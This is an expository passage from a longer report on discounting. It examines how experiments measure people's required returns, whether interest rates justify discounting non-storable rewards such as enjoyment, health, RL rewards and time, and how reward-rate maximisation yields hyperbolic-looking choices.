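Researchers can ask people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and use the choices to estimate each person's required rate of return, the lowest return for which that person will wait. Someone indifferent between 20 dollars today and 30 dollars in a week requires 50 per cent for the week. Cohen and colleagues warn that this rate describes a choice and is not necessarily a preference.

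*Estimating Individual Discount Rates in Denmark* (Harrison, Lau and Williams, 2001) gives the example of a woman whose true discount rate is 30 per cent but who can borrow at 14 per cent. If a researcher offers her 100 dollars now or 120 in a year, she should take the 120, because she can borrow 100 now, spend it, repay 114 when the researcher pays her and keep 6. She should accept any return above 14 per cent, so a researcher who ignores her access to loans will conclude that her discount rate is 14 per cent. Access to savings can mislead the researcher in the same way. Someone with a true rate of 3 per cent who can earn 10 per cent at a bank should refuse to wait for the researcher's 5 per cent.

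Coller and Williams (1999) tested whether university students make these comparisons. The students chose between real payments about six months apart. Some saw the annual interest rates their choices implied, and some also learned the current market rates. Students who had both kinds of information revealed annual discount rates of 15 to 17.5 per cent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent in the control session, and their answers varied less. Harrison and colleagues suggest that people may try to compare the experiment with outside investments but make mistakes converting dollar amounts into interest rates.

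Harrison and colleagues then applied the method to a representative sample of 268 Danes aged 19 to 75. The earlier payment came after a month, and the later one 6, 12, 24 or 36 months after that. Delaying the earlier payment meant that both involved similar trouble and risk of default. The researchers also asked what interest rates participants faced elsewhere and allowed for them in the analysis. Discount rates did not depend on the length of the delay, but they differed between social groups and fell with age after middle age. Cohen and colleagues give the average as 28 per cent a year.

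Other experiments have found very different rates. *Latent Process Heterogeneity in Discounting Behavior* (Coller, Harrison and Rutström, 2010) compares the 28 per cent with about 16 per cent in Coller and Williams's experiment, 10 per cent in a 2008 study by Andersen and colleagues, and 472 per cent in a study by Benhabib and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from assumptions about utility. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, some of the required return compensates for that rather than for waiting. In the simplest model, people spend each payment on the day it arrives and have no other spending. The discount rate is then the required return times 1 − η, where η has the same meaning as in the Ramsey rule. Coller and colleagues put η at roughly 0.5 in American laboratory experiments, which would halve the estimated rate. The correction disappears if other spending is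 large, because a small payment then hardly changes the value of an extra dollar.

Cubitt and Read (2007) showed that access to saving causes trouble even when the required return lies between a person's lending and borrowing rates. Suppose someone spends 10 dollars on each of two days and can save without interest but cannot borrow. She has logarithmic utility and cares equally about both days, so she prefers the plan with the larger product of the two days' spending.

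| Plan | First day | Second day | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 15 on the first day and spend it all | 25 | 10 | 250 |
| Take 20 on the second day | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| Take 15 on the first day and save half | 17.5 | 17.5 | 306.25 |

Suppose a person gives two days equal weight and can choose a payment of 15 on the first or 20 on the second. If she had to spend each payment on the day it arrived, she would wait for the 20. Since she can save, she takes the 15 and splits it between the two days. A researcher who assumes that she spends the 15 at once will wrongly conclude that she is impatient.

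### Evidence that cash and interest rates matter

Krupka and Stephens (2013) studied how required returns changed with people's finances. According to Cohen and colleagues, the study used survey data on 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974. Required returns fell when a household's finances improved, as they should if a shortage of cash had been pushing them up. Over the same period, measured required returns rose by 35 percentage points. Krupka and Stephens thought changing finances and inflation explained their findings better than a change in patience.

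Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) compared people on low incomes before and after payday. The extra weight that participants gave to immediate money differed significantly between the two times, but their choices about when to do work did not. A payday changes how much cash someone has, so it should affect decisions about money more than decisions about effort.

People also don't always spend the money as soon as they get it. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) let participants take a cheque at once or wait two weeks for a larger one. More than half of those who chose the earlier cheque then waited more than two weeks to cash it, so they were not in a hurry to spend the money, whatever their reason for choosing it.

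Cohen and colleagues calculate that if people plan ahead, as in the standard model, an experimental payment of 100 dollars at age 20 should raise spending by only about 5 dollars a year, or roughly a penny a day. Even a student who expects a much higher income after graduating in two years should spend only about 15 cents more a day until then. Yet nearly 90 per cent of the papers they surveyed assumed that people consumed the rewards as soon as they received them.

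### Effort, food and drink

Experiments can avoid this problem by using something that participants cannot put in a bank. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked people to plan how much of a tedious task they would do in different future weeks. When the time came to work, some participants could revise their plans, and they tended to postpone work.

The three economists summarised this tendency with an extra factor that applies to everything that is not immediate. A value of 1 means that people give the present no special treatment. The economists estimated 0.90 for work and 0.97 for money, which was still significantly below 1. At 0.90, someone who had been willing to do the work this week rather than next is tempted to delay once it is due, because the same work next week counts only 90 per cent as much as it otherwise would. Money should show less of this effect if people can separate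 the date they are paid from the date they spend the money.

Experiments with food and drink often show the same pull towards the present. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered people healthy and unhealthy snacks. They chose unhealthy snacks 51 per cent of the time when they would eat them a week later, and 83 per cent when they would eat them straight away. McClure and colleagues (2007) gave thirsty participants a choice between two squirts of juice five minutes apart. About 40 per cent took the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, 30 per cent when it was 10 minutes away, and 20 per cent when it was 20 minutes away.

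Food and effort are not perfect measures either. A participant can skip an afternoon snack after eating in the laboratory, or take a break after a hard task. If these adjustments are large enough, the experiment moves less utility from one date to another than the researcher thinks. Researchers also have to estimate how utility changes with the amount, because two hours of a dull task may be more than twice as unpleasant as one.

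### What money choices can still reveal

If everyone compared experimental payments with outside loans and savings, the discount rates implied by their choices should fall between market lending and borrowing rates. *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) notes that experimental discount rates are frequently higher than market rates would suggest. *On Measuring Time Preferences* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger, 2013) cites Coller and Williams's results as evidence that, even when the full comparison with outside markets is explained to participants, their answers still differ and do not settle into a reasonable range of borrowing and lending rates. Information about interest rates seems to lower measured discount rates on average, but it does not lead everyone to choose by comparing the payments with market rates.

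In their own experiment, Andreoni and colleagues assume that participants respond to the rates on offer in the laboratory. They gave 64 undergraduates choices such as 19 dollars today or 20 in five weeks, which they equate to a yearly interest rate of 65 per cent, and 11 dollars today or 20 in five weeks, which they equate to 4,276 per cent. Someone who could borrow at 20 per cent a year should wait in both cases, however impatient she is. Someone who takes the earlier payment may be impatient, but she may also be unable to get a loan, doubt that the later payment will arrive, or not have thought of borrowing.

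Coller and colleagues assumed that the 87 students in their experiment lacked access to perfect capital markets, and the students' answers to a financial questionnaire supported this. But lack of credit does not by itself turn a required return into a discount rate, as the examples of the student and the two days' spending show. Andersen and colleagues (2008) found that their model fitted best when they assumed that people spent payments on receipt. That result also has a weakness, because they estimated utility from gambles while assuming that people spent the winnings at once.

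People's choices about money do seem to reflect something lasting about them. Cohen and colleagues report that when Kirby (2009) retested people after five weeks or a year, the returns they required correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with those they had required the first time. In a Swedish study of about 12,000 people, 13-year-olds chose between 130 dollars now and 1,300 dollars in five years, which is a return of about 58 per cent a year for waiting. The 13 per cent who preferred the earlier sum tended to have worse outcomes later in life, and the choice helped to predict education, earnings, unemployment and early death.

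People's choices between money now and money later are usually only weakly related to any single behaviour. Chabris and colleagues (2008) compared these choices with behaviours such as smoking, exercise and saving. In the median comparison, the choices explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation between people, but they explained about 10 per cent of the variation in an index that combined the behaviours. Trust or financial knowledge may account for part of even this connection, because either can affect both answers in an experiment and decisions elsewhere.

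Cohen and colleagues conclude that money experiments are poorly suited to measuring time preference if utility depends on consumption. They acknowledge a coherent alternative, in which people care directly about when they receive income, but most economists do not accept it. They expect some researchers to keep using money, and others to study consumption and effort or to look for other explanations of money choices, such as mistrust, temptation and confusion about future rewards. Their review supports using money choices as a rough predictor of behaviour whose exact cause is uncertain. It gives little support for treating a required return of 28 per cent as a 28 per cent discount rate on satisfaction.

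### Inferring a discount factor from an agent's policy

Researchers who study artificial agents can remove some of these uncertainties because they often know the rewards exactly. In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi try to infer an agent's discount factor from its policy. Even with full knowledge of the environment, they generally find a range of possible factors.

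In the simplest example, an agent can receive 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 in every later period. If its discount factor is γ, the first option is worth 1 and the second γ/(1 − γ), so they are worth the same at γ = 1/2. If the agent waits, an observer learns only that γ is at least 1/2.

The general method uses Smallwood's result that, as γ rises from 0 towards 1, the best policy changes a finite number of times, and in only one state each time. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues compare the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in a single state. For each pair, they solve for the values of γ at which the two policies are equally good, then check whether the observed policy is the best one on either side of those values.

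In the bus-engine example from earlier in the report, the manager's two policies differ only in what to do with a high-mileage engine, and they are equally good when γ = 0.7/1.15, or about 0.61. Someone who sees the manager replace the engine can conclude that γ is at least 0.61, but cannot tell whether it is 0.7 or 0.99.

Allowing for mistakes can greatly widen the range of γ that fits an agent's behaviour. In a four-state example, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues find a policy that is best only when γ is above about 0.91. If they also accept near-best policies, with a tolerance of 0.1, any γ from 0.09 upwards fits the same behaviour.

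The method assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, the reward for every action and the probabilities of what follows each one. It also assumes that γ is constant and that the agent chooses optimally or nearly optimally. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues contrast it with an approach by Giwa and colleagues, which estimates the rewards and the discount factor together. That approach needs less prior knowledge, but it searches for a single good fit and may miss a better one.

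An error in the environment model alone can lead an observer to infer the wrong discount factor. Suppose the agent from the start of this section takes 1 unit now instead of 1.05 next period. If the observer's model has no way to invest, the choice implies that γ is at most 0.952. If the model includes growth of 10 per cent a period, an agent with γ = 1 would make the same choice.

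## Agents that cannot save or invest what they receive

Interest makes 100 now better than 100 next year for someone who can turn the first sum into 105 in the meantime. It does nothing for someone whose payoff is a pleasant afternoon, because once the afternoon is over there is nothing left to deposit. The argument that the interest-rate reading fails for such an agent has three premises and a conclusion:

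1. The interest-rate reading gives an early payoff more weight because of what the agent can produce with it before the later date.
2. An agent can produce something with a payoff only if it can carry the payoff forward, or exchange it for something that it can carry forward.
3. Some agents use up their payoffs on receipt.
4. The interest-rate reading therefore gives those agents no reason to discount.

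The first premise follows from the definition of the reading. The second states a necessary but not sufficient condition, since Fisher's hard-tack keeps perfectly but earns nothing. The third is a claim about particular agents, so it has to be checked for each agent.

The conclusion removes one reason to discount, but it does not show that γ = 1. An agent that can have ten pleasant minutes today or eleven tomorrow might take the ten because it doubts it will be around tomorrow, or because it prefers its pleasures early. Either reason could justify a factor below 10/11, but a bank's interest rate could not, so a designer who chose 0.9 for this agent because investments earn about 11 per cent would need a different justification.

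### Benefits that people reinvest and benefits that they enjoy

In moral philosophy, *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) applies this argument to governments. Parfit criticized the social discount rate, which reduces the moral importance of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage a year. He accepted discounting money for inflation, but objected to discounting people's enjoyment or deaths, as measured when they occur.

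Parfit examines six arguments for a social discount rate, one of which appeals to opportunity costs. If people receive a benefit early, they can sometimes use it to produce further benefits. Parfit accepts this argument for returns that someone reinvests, but not for benefits that people consume. His example is a proposed airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Without the airport, people would enjoy the countryside every year. A social discount rate makes their enjoyment in later years count for much less than in the first, but opportunity costs don't justify this because people cannot reinvest the enjoyment.

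Suppose the countryside gives its visitors enjoyment worth £1 million every year from next year on, and the airport brings a single gain worth £25 million now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the countryside has a present value of £20 million, so the airport is worth more. If the gain is cash, this result makes sense, because the town can invest the £25 million at 5 per cent and spend £1.25 million a year for ever on something that visitors value more than the view. If the gain is a year of pleasant journeys, the travellers use it up, and later visitors lose £1 million worth of enjoyment a year and get nothing in return. Discounting favours the airport in both cases. The town could turn the second case into the first, but only by actually charging the travellers and investing the fares.

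In Parfit's second example, a policy might cause genetic deformities, and the government plans to pay a large sum to each affected child. It would have to set aside nearly the whole sum for a child affected next year, but perhaps only a tenth for a child affected in twenty years, if the money earned about 12 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, it would need 38 per cent. Later deformities are therefore cheaper to compensate, but they are no less bad for the children. If the government will not pay, perhaps because it cannot tell which deformities its policy caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant. Parfit worries that a government that has already adopted a discount rate may not notice this.

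Parfit calls this the hardest of the six arguments to assess, and he grants that a discount rate may be a convenient way to calculate opportunity costs. But economists could list the benefits and costs at each date, including the returns on whatever people reinvest, and compare the lists without discounting. In the airport example, this means comparing £1.25 million a year with £1 million a year if the town invests the money. Unlike a fixed discount rate, the list stays accurate in periods when investment brings no return. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen published the argument again in 1992, using the same airport example.

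### Money, food and reward

Money usually doesn't meet the third premise, because people can save it. A lunch voucher that expires tonight is an exception if its holder cannot sell it. Although the voucher has a price in pounds, no interest rate gives her a reason to prefer today's voucher to tomorrow's.

Whether interest gives perishable food a discount factor depends on whether the owner can trade. A strawberry grower can sell today's crop, bank the money and buy strawberries next month, so interest and strawberry prices together determine a discount factor for strawberries. A forager who lives alone and whose berries rot overnight cannot do this. He may still prefer berries today, but because he is hungry, not because he could earn a return by saving them. A meal gives him both enjoyment and energy, but he can carry forward only the energy, which may help him find more food tomorrow.

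A reinforcement learner's reward is closer to enjoyment than to a resource it could save. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the standard model with an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, receives 7 units of reinforcement, and moves to state 15, where it has two possible actions. Its next reward depends on the new state and the action it chooses there. If the same move had given it 70 units instead of 7, the agent would still be in state 15, with the same two actions leading to the same consequences. Its score would be higher, but it could not use the extra 63 units for anything.

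Even if a designer adds a bank balance that the agent can spend from, the agent carries forward the balance and not the reward.

### Years of health

Nobody can save a year of good health and get back 1.05 years later, because the year is over once they have lived it. A healthy person may earn more money or avoid later illness, but an analyst can count these as separate benefits. Some methods of cost-benefit analysis still discount health gains at the same rate as money.

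The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, criticises the social opportunity cost method, which takes its discount rate from what the money could earn elsewhere. In the centre's example, a project costs 1 billion dollars and later yields 2 billion dollars' worth of health and 2 billion in cash. The method gives these benefits a combined present value of 926 million, half from health and half from cash, so the project fails. The centre objects that the cash is more useful, because its owner could invest it and later buy more than 2 billion dollars' worth of health.

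The value of being able to spend the cash later depends on how its owner weights later health. If the cash earns 5 per cent a year and prices stay the same, an owner who waits a year can buy 5 per cent more health. This benefits an owner who gives healthy years equal weight at every date, but not one who discounts health at 5 per cent a year, for whom the larger amount later is worth exactly as much as the smaller amount now.

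The case for discounting health and money at the same rate starts with the budget that pays for treatment. Suppose a clinic can give a patient one healthy year for £10,000. If it saves the money at 5 per cent, it has £10,500 next year, which pays for 1.05 healthy years at the same price. The clinic can therefore exchange health now for more health later, even though no patient can. Its health-rate of interest, or own rate on health, is 5 per cent.

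The health-rate changes if the price of treatment changes. If the price rises by 2 per cent a year, the £10,500 buys only 1.029 healthy years, so the rate is 2.9 per cent. If the price rises by 5 per cent, the rate is zero. If the clinic has to return unspent money at the end of the year, it cannot exchange healthy years now for healthy years next year. A single rate for health and money is therefore right for the clinic only if it can save its budget and the price of a healthy year stays constant. Even then, the rate describes what the clinic can do with its money, and the clinic may value healthy years next year just as much as healthy years now.

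Supporters of a single rate can reply that equal weights lead to absurd advice. If the clinic gives healthy years equal weight at every date, saving the £10,000 is better than treating someone today. The same is true next year and every year after that, so the clinic never treats anyone. The earlier example of a growing resource with no deadline raised the same problem. Discounting health at 5 per cent removes the advantage of waiting.

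Discounting may remove the demand for sacrifice for the wrong reason. Parfit considers a related argument, that without a discount rate a small benefit lasting far into the future could demand any amount of sacrifice now. He answers that people who reject such sacrifices believe there is a limit to what one generation must give up, or that benefits should be shared fairly between generations. They should say so directly, since they do not really believe that later benefits matter less. The clinic's patients today have a claim to treatment for similar reasons.

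A discount rate can also give the wrong answer when nobody has to make a sacrifice. Suppose a government can prevent either 1,000 deaths next year or 2,000 deaths nineteen years after that, at the same cost today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the 2,000 later deaths count as 791 deaths next year, so the government chooses to prevent the 1,000.

Not all economists use opportunity costs to choose a public discount rate. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, contrasts the opportunity cost principle with the principle that a government should respect its citizens' preferences about time. The two give the same rate only in special circumstances. According to Robinson, developments in economic theory had separated opportunity costs from the choice of a social rate, and theoretically inclined economists were putting more emphasis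 on citizens' preferences. An analyst who follows them can count what a health budget would have earned elsewhere as a cost and choose the weight on later health separately. Parfit would still object to basing that weight on a vote, because most people's caring less about later harms does not show that they are right to.

### Cooperation with and without a bank

The payoffs in a repeated game can be either money or utility. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both cooperate until someone defects, then both defect forever.

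If the discount factor is δ, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. The threat of retaliation is credible, because neither player can do better than defect while the other defects for ever. If the payoff from defecting alone rises from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 0.78.

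If the payoffs are money and both players can save and borrow at 10 per cent a period, both have a discount factor of 0.909, well above 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period. Depositing the gain yields only 0.2 a period, so defecting is a bad investment unless interest is above 100 per cent a period. Even a very impatient player would do better to cooperate and borrow against the future payments of 3.

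If the payoffs are utility, the extra 2 is enjoyment, which the player cannot deposit, so no interest rate determines δ. Suppose the interest rate rises from 10 to 150 per cent a period. For players who receive money, δ falls to 0.4 and cooperation breaks down, but players who receive utility have no reason to change their behaviour. Their δ may still be below 0.5, but only because of something else, such as impatience or a chance that the game will end.

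Players who receive money but have to spend it at once are in the second group, and their threshold changes too. Suppose the utility of spending an amount is its square root. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 then become 2.24, 1.73, 1 and 0. Defecting gains 0.50 now and loses 0.73 in each later period, so cooperation requires a δ of only about 0.41. An analyst who knows the payments therefore cannot determine the players' discount factors or the threshold without also knowing whether the players can save.

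Writers on repeated games do not always make clear whether the discount factor reflects interest. Rasmusen defines it as the value of one dollar received after one period, but the two sources of discounting he names are time preference and the probability that the game stops, not the interest the dollar could earn.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, note that repeated interaction explains real cooperation much more plausibly if players need a discount factor of at least 0.7 than if they need one of at least 0.9999. For players who can save and earn interest on their payoffs, a threshold of 0.7 allows interest rates of up to about 43 per cent a period, while 0.9999 allows only about 0.01 per cent.

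### Tools, owners and stocks that lose value

An agent might use early rewards to get tools or skills that help it earn more later. Suppose an agent that lives for six periods can either earn 10 in the first period and nothing afterwards, or earn 8 in the first period and also acquire a tool that adds 1 in each of the remaining five. Without discounting, the second option is worth 13, so the agent takes it. If the tool arrived one period late, the total would be 12. The environment model therefore already includes the benefit of getting the tool early, and adding a discount factor would count that benefit twice.

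A reinforcement learner uses its rewards to work out which actions are good, so an early reward can help it learn skills sooner. An early penalty can teach it just as much, so the agent has a reason to want information early, but no reason to weight a reward by its date.

A machine's owner may be able to invest what the machine earns. Suppose a company has a mining machine that can earn 100 this year or 105 next year, but not both. If the company can invest at 10 per cent, it should prefer the 100, and its engineers can make the machine choose it by setting its discount factor to 0.909. If the company's return falls to 4 per cent, the engineers should raise the factor to 0.962 so that the machine waits for the 105. The factor depends on the company's return, so it has to change when the return does, even if the machine stays the same.

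The factor is also suitable only for the money in the machine's reward. If the reward includes a penalty for injuring workers, a weight of 0.909 makes an injury next year count about 9 per cent less than the same injury this year. The company cannot invest an avoided injury, so its return on capital does not justify the difference.

Another objection is that agents might be able to keep their rewards, but the rewards slowly lose value. Dohmen and Trivedi study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023). Their example is an employee of a used-car dealership who decides where to buy the next car. The employee wants to maximise the discounted total value of the cars in stock over time, and each car loses value after it arrives.

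Let d be the share of its value that a car keeps each period, and let γ be the discount factor. A car worth 1 on arrival adds 1 to the stock's value in that period, d in the next, d² in the one after that, and so on. Discounted back to the day it arrived, its total contribution is

1 + γd + (γd)² + … = 1/(1 − γd).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.8, this is 1/0.28, or about 3.57. Every reward gets the same multiplier, whenever it arrives, so the best policy is the one the employee would choose under ordinary discounting.

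The employee might have to choose between a market where a cheap car is easy to find and one where a valuable car is hard to find. Faster depreciation does not affect this choice, because it reduces the value of both plans in the same proportion. Dohmen and Trivedi point out that intuition might suggest otherwise, since faster depreciation could seem to favour either market.

Depreciation does not explain the discount factor either. Dohmen and Trivedi introduce the discount factor γ separately from depreciation, and in the dealership example it can stand for the chance that the business keeps operating. They also consider an employee who maximises the long-run average value of the stock without discounting. If the dealership buys cars worth 3, 4 and 5 in a repeating cycle, and the cars keep 80 per cent of their value each period, the average purchase is worth 4 and the average stock is worth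 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Buying a particular car earlier or later does not change this average.

If the employee cares only about the stock's value on a fixed closing date, depreciation is a reason to buy late. A car bought one period before closing keeps only 80 per cent of its value, so the implied discount factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. This is above 1 for the same reason as with Fisher's figs.

### Lending between players

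Players who cannot save may still be able to trade with each other across time. In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) studied two players with different discount factors. Both can gain if the impatient player gets more of the payoffs early and the patient player gets more later.

Suppose two players with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 share a prize of 1 in each period. Game theorists often normalise a player's discounted sum by multiplying it by one minus the discount factor, so that receiving 1 in every period is worth 1. An even split in every period is then worth 0.5 to each player.

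| Who gets the prizes | Impatient player (0.5) | Patient player (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split in every period | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Impatient player gets the first, patient player gets the rest | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Impatient player gets the first two, patient player gets the rest | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The impatient player values the first prize alone as much as half of every prize for ever. If it also gets the second prize and the patient player gets the rest, both do better than with an even split. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that, with suitable discount factors, each player can get close to the most it could get on its own. For example, if the factors are 0.5 and 0.999 and the impatient player gets the first seven prizes, each player gets about 0.99 of the value it would place on having every prize.

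These trades amount to loans. The impatient player would give up to 2 units of prize next period for 1 now, while the patient player would lend 1 unit for anything above 1.11. A loan at any interest rate between 11 and 100 per cent therefore benefits both. But this range comes from the players' discount factors, so it cannot explain those factors. If both factors were 0.9, or both were 1, no loan would make both players better off.

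Lending lets the players exchange early prizes for later ones. If the patient player will lend and borrow any amount at 20 per cent, the impatient player should apply a discount factor of 1/1.2 to prizes, much as Fisher's landowner discounts income at the market rate. That factor applies only to the prizes, which can change hands, and not to the enjoyment each player gets from them.

Players with access to a bank may still have different discount factors. As Dasgupta and Ghosh report, Lehrer and Pauzner argue that players who receive money and can borrow elsewhere may face different interest rates because their finances differ. A player whose rate is 10 per cent has a discount factor of 0.909 for money, and one whose rate is 25 per cent has a factor of 0.8. They too can gain by lending to each other at a rate between 10 and 25 per cent.

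Players with the same discount factor can sometimes trade if they are at different stages of life. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) studies games in which older players leave as younger ones join, so that generations overlap. Suppose each player lives for two periods and has a discount factor of 0.9, and one young and one old player share a prize worth 1 each period. An even split gives each player 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 over a lifetime. Always giving the whole prize to the young player gives everyone 1, except the player who is already old at the start.

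In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people make such trades. They had 204 participants at Princeton play repeated games in pairs. In each round, a pair could coordinate to give either player 6 points and the other 1. If they failed, both got nothing. The researchers created different discount factors by giving each player a separate chance of continuing after every round, and they let the pairs discuss a plan before each game.

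With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, the plan with the highest combined payoff gives the impatient player 6 points in each of the first two rounds and the patient player 6 points in every later round. The normalised payoffs are 5.55 and 5.05, compared with 3.5 each if both players received the average of 6 and 1 in every round. In nearly all the games, participants came close to this plan, with the impatient player getting the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds and the patient player getting it afterwards. With factors of 0.3 and 0.4, the most common pattern was to take turns, although a substantial share of pairs gave the impatient player the higher payoff in the first round and the patient player the higher payoff in all the rest.

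The participants could not earn interest on their points, which the researchers converted into dollars at a fixed rate. The different chances of continuing were enough to make trade worthwhile.

Such a trade works only if the player who benefits first keeps cooperating afterwards. In the experiment, the impatient player still earned 1 point in each later round by coordinating, and would have earned nothing by refusing. In the prize example, the impatient player gets nothing after its early prizes, so if it could secure 0.1 a period by refusing to take part, it would refuse as soon as its turn was over. A patient player who foresaw this would not agree to the plan. Lehrer and Pauzner find that some plans that are worthwhile for both players at the outset usually cannot be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are.

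## Time as a resource that cannot be stored

Nobody can bank or lend an hour, whereas players who cannot bank a prize can sometimes lend it to each other. Someone who wastes an hour on Tuesday still has only 24 on Wednesday, so the wasted hour earns no interest. Abdellaoui, Gutierrez and Kemel (2018), in *Temporal discounting of gains and losses of time*, point out that a person has to enjoy a free hour, or endure a working one, in the period in which it falls. She can pay somebody to clean her house, but this only changes how she uses the day. Interest therefore gives her no reason to prefer a free hour this week to one next week.

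Saving time is different from storing it. A commuter who takes a faster train may arrive 20 minutes earlier, but she has to use those minutes that morning.

But she can move work from one day to another. A student with an essay due next Friday can write it this afternoon and have next Thursday afternoon free, exchanging three free hours now for three later, much as Fisher's sailors could move hard-tack from one year to the next. Sometimes the exchange earns a return. Abdellaoui and colleagues give the example of writing up the minutes of a meeting, which may take longer once the memory has faded. If the job takes an hour today and an hour and a half next week, doing it today returns 50 per cent. The return comes from the task, so someone with no work to bring forward cannot earn it.

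### Freed time as a reason to choose the smaller reward

An agent that earns no interest and is not impatient can still have reason to choose a small early reward over a larger late one, because the early reward lets it finish sooner. Suppose an animal spends its day choosing between two levers. Lever S gives 2 units of food after 2 seconds, and lever L gives 4 units after 6 seconds. The animal wants as much food as possible over the whole day and does not care when the food arrives. Its best choice depends on when the next trial starts.

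| When the next trial starts | Food per second from S | Food per second from L | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the reward | 1 | 0.67 | S |
| 10 seconds after the reward | 0.167 | 0.25 | L |
| 30 seconds after the last trial started | 0.067 | 0.133 | L |

With no pause, choosing S frees 4 seconds, enough for two more presses and another 4 units of food. With a pause of 10 seconds, a full round of S takes 12 seconds, so the 4 freed seconds cover only a third of a round and yield 0.67 units, less than the 2 units the animal gives up by not choosing L. Both levers yield food at the same rate when the pause is 2 seconds. If every trial lasts 30 seconds, choosing S frees no time, because the animal waits longer for the next trial.

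An observer who explained these choices with a constant discount factor would infer a factor below 0.84 per second in the first case and above 0.84 in the other two, even though the animal's preferences are the same in all three.

### The opportunity cost of time

The opportunity cost of time is what an agent could have gained from the best alternative use of that time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, eLife, 2025) derives this cost for an agent that maximises its long-run reward per unit of time, also a formal criterion in reinforcement learning. In the paper, a "pursuit" is any activity that takes time and may bring a reward.

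Suppose a pursuit brings a reward a and takes time t. Between one such pursuit and the next, the agent spends time T on other things and earns b from them. Its overall reward rate is

G = (a + b)/(t + T).

The pursuit's value, V, is the instant reward that would give the agent the same overall rate:

V = a − Gt.

Here Gt is the amount of food the animal gives up by spending time t. For lever L with a 10-second pause and no other food, G is 0.25 units per second, so the animal gives up 1.5 units over the 6 seconds and V is 2.5. An animal that received 2.5 units instantly every 10 seconds would also average 0.25 units per second. The same calculation for lever S gives a V of 1.67, so L is better.

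The pursuit's own reward is part of G, so the two terms in this formula depend on each other. Sutlief and colleagues therefore rewrite it as

V = (a − (b/T)t) × T/(t + T).

The first factor subtracts what the agent would have earned from its other activities during the pursuit. Sutlief and colleagues use the term "opportunity cost" only for this amount. The second factor reduces what is left, and they call the reduction the "apportionment cost". In one of their examples, a pursuit brings 4 units in 4 seconds, and the agent otherwise earns 0.7 units in 3 seconds. The opportunity cost is 0.93 and the apportionment cost is 1.75, which leaves a value of 1.31.

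Lever L shows why the second cost exists. If the animal finds no food during the pause, it misses none by waiting for L, so the opportunity cost in the narrow sense is zero. But while it waits for one reward from L, it cannot start working towards the next. The ordinary definition of opportunity cost covers both costs if starting the next round counts as another use of the time.

The journal published the reviews of the paper by Sutlief and colleagues. One reviewer pointed out that versions of the basic formula, V = a − Gt, date back to McNamara's work in 1982, and Sutlief and colleagues added the credit. Another still found the apportionment cost hard to understand after the revision and recommended focusing on the factor T/(t + T).

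Under the formula, an agent should accept a single offer if the offer's reward rate, a/t, is higher than the rate the agent earns otherwise, b/T. When choosing between two offers, it should take the longer one if the extra reward per extra second is higher than the agent's overall rate. L brings 2 more units than S and takes 4 more seconds, so the extra reward is 0.5 units per extra second. If the animal can also find food during the 10-second pause, its best decisions are as follows.

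| Food per second during the pause | Choice between S and L | L offered alone | S offered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | L | Accept | Accept |
| 0.4 to 0.67 | S | Accept | Accept |
| 0.67 to 1 | S | Refuse | Accept |
| Above 1 | S | Refuse | Refuse |

An animal that switches from L to S as its surroundings get richer is still maximising its food per second, though it may look less patient.

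### Why the resulting curve looks hyperbolic

If the agent earns nothing between pursuits, the value of a reward simplifies to

V = a/(1 + t/T).

Psychologists have long fitted animals' choices with a hyperbolic discounting curve of this shape, a/(1 + kt). They usually treat k as a measure of the animal's impatience and choose the value that fits best. For an agent that maximises its reward rate, k is 1/T, so it depends on the length of the pause.

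With a pause of 10 seconds, the first second of delay removes 9.1 per cent of a reward's value, but the eleventh removes only 4.8 per cent of what remains. A constant discount factor would remove the same share each second. This difference can reverse the animal's choice when both rewards are delayed further. With no pause between trials, the animal chooses S. If the experimenter adds 4 seconds before both rewards, S yields 2/6 = 0.33 per second and L yields 4/10 = 0.40, so the animal chooses L. Under a constant discount factor, the animal would still choose S, because the extra delay would multiply both values by the same number.

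Sutlief and colleagues show that maximising the reward rate can require such reversals, which psychologists and economists have often taken as a sign of irrationality. If the 4-second wait is part of every round, this animal also sticks to its plan, because S would still bring less food per second of the round than L after the wait is over. By contrast, Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which weights payments by 1/(1 + t), changes its mind as the earlier payment approaches.

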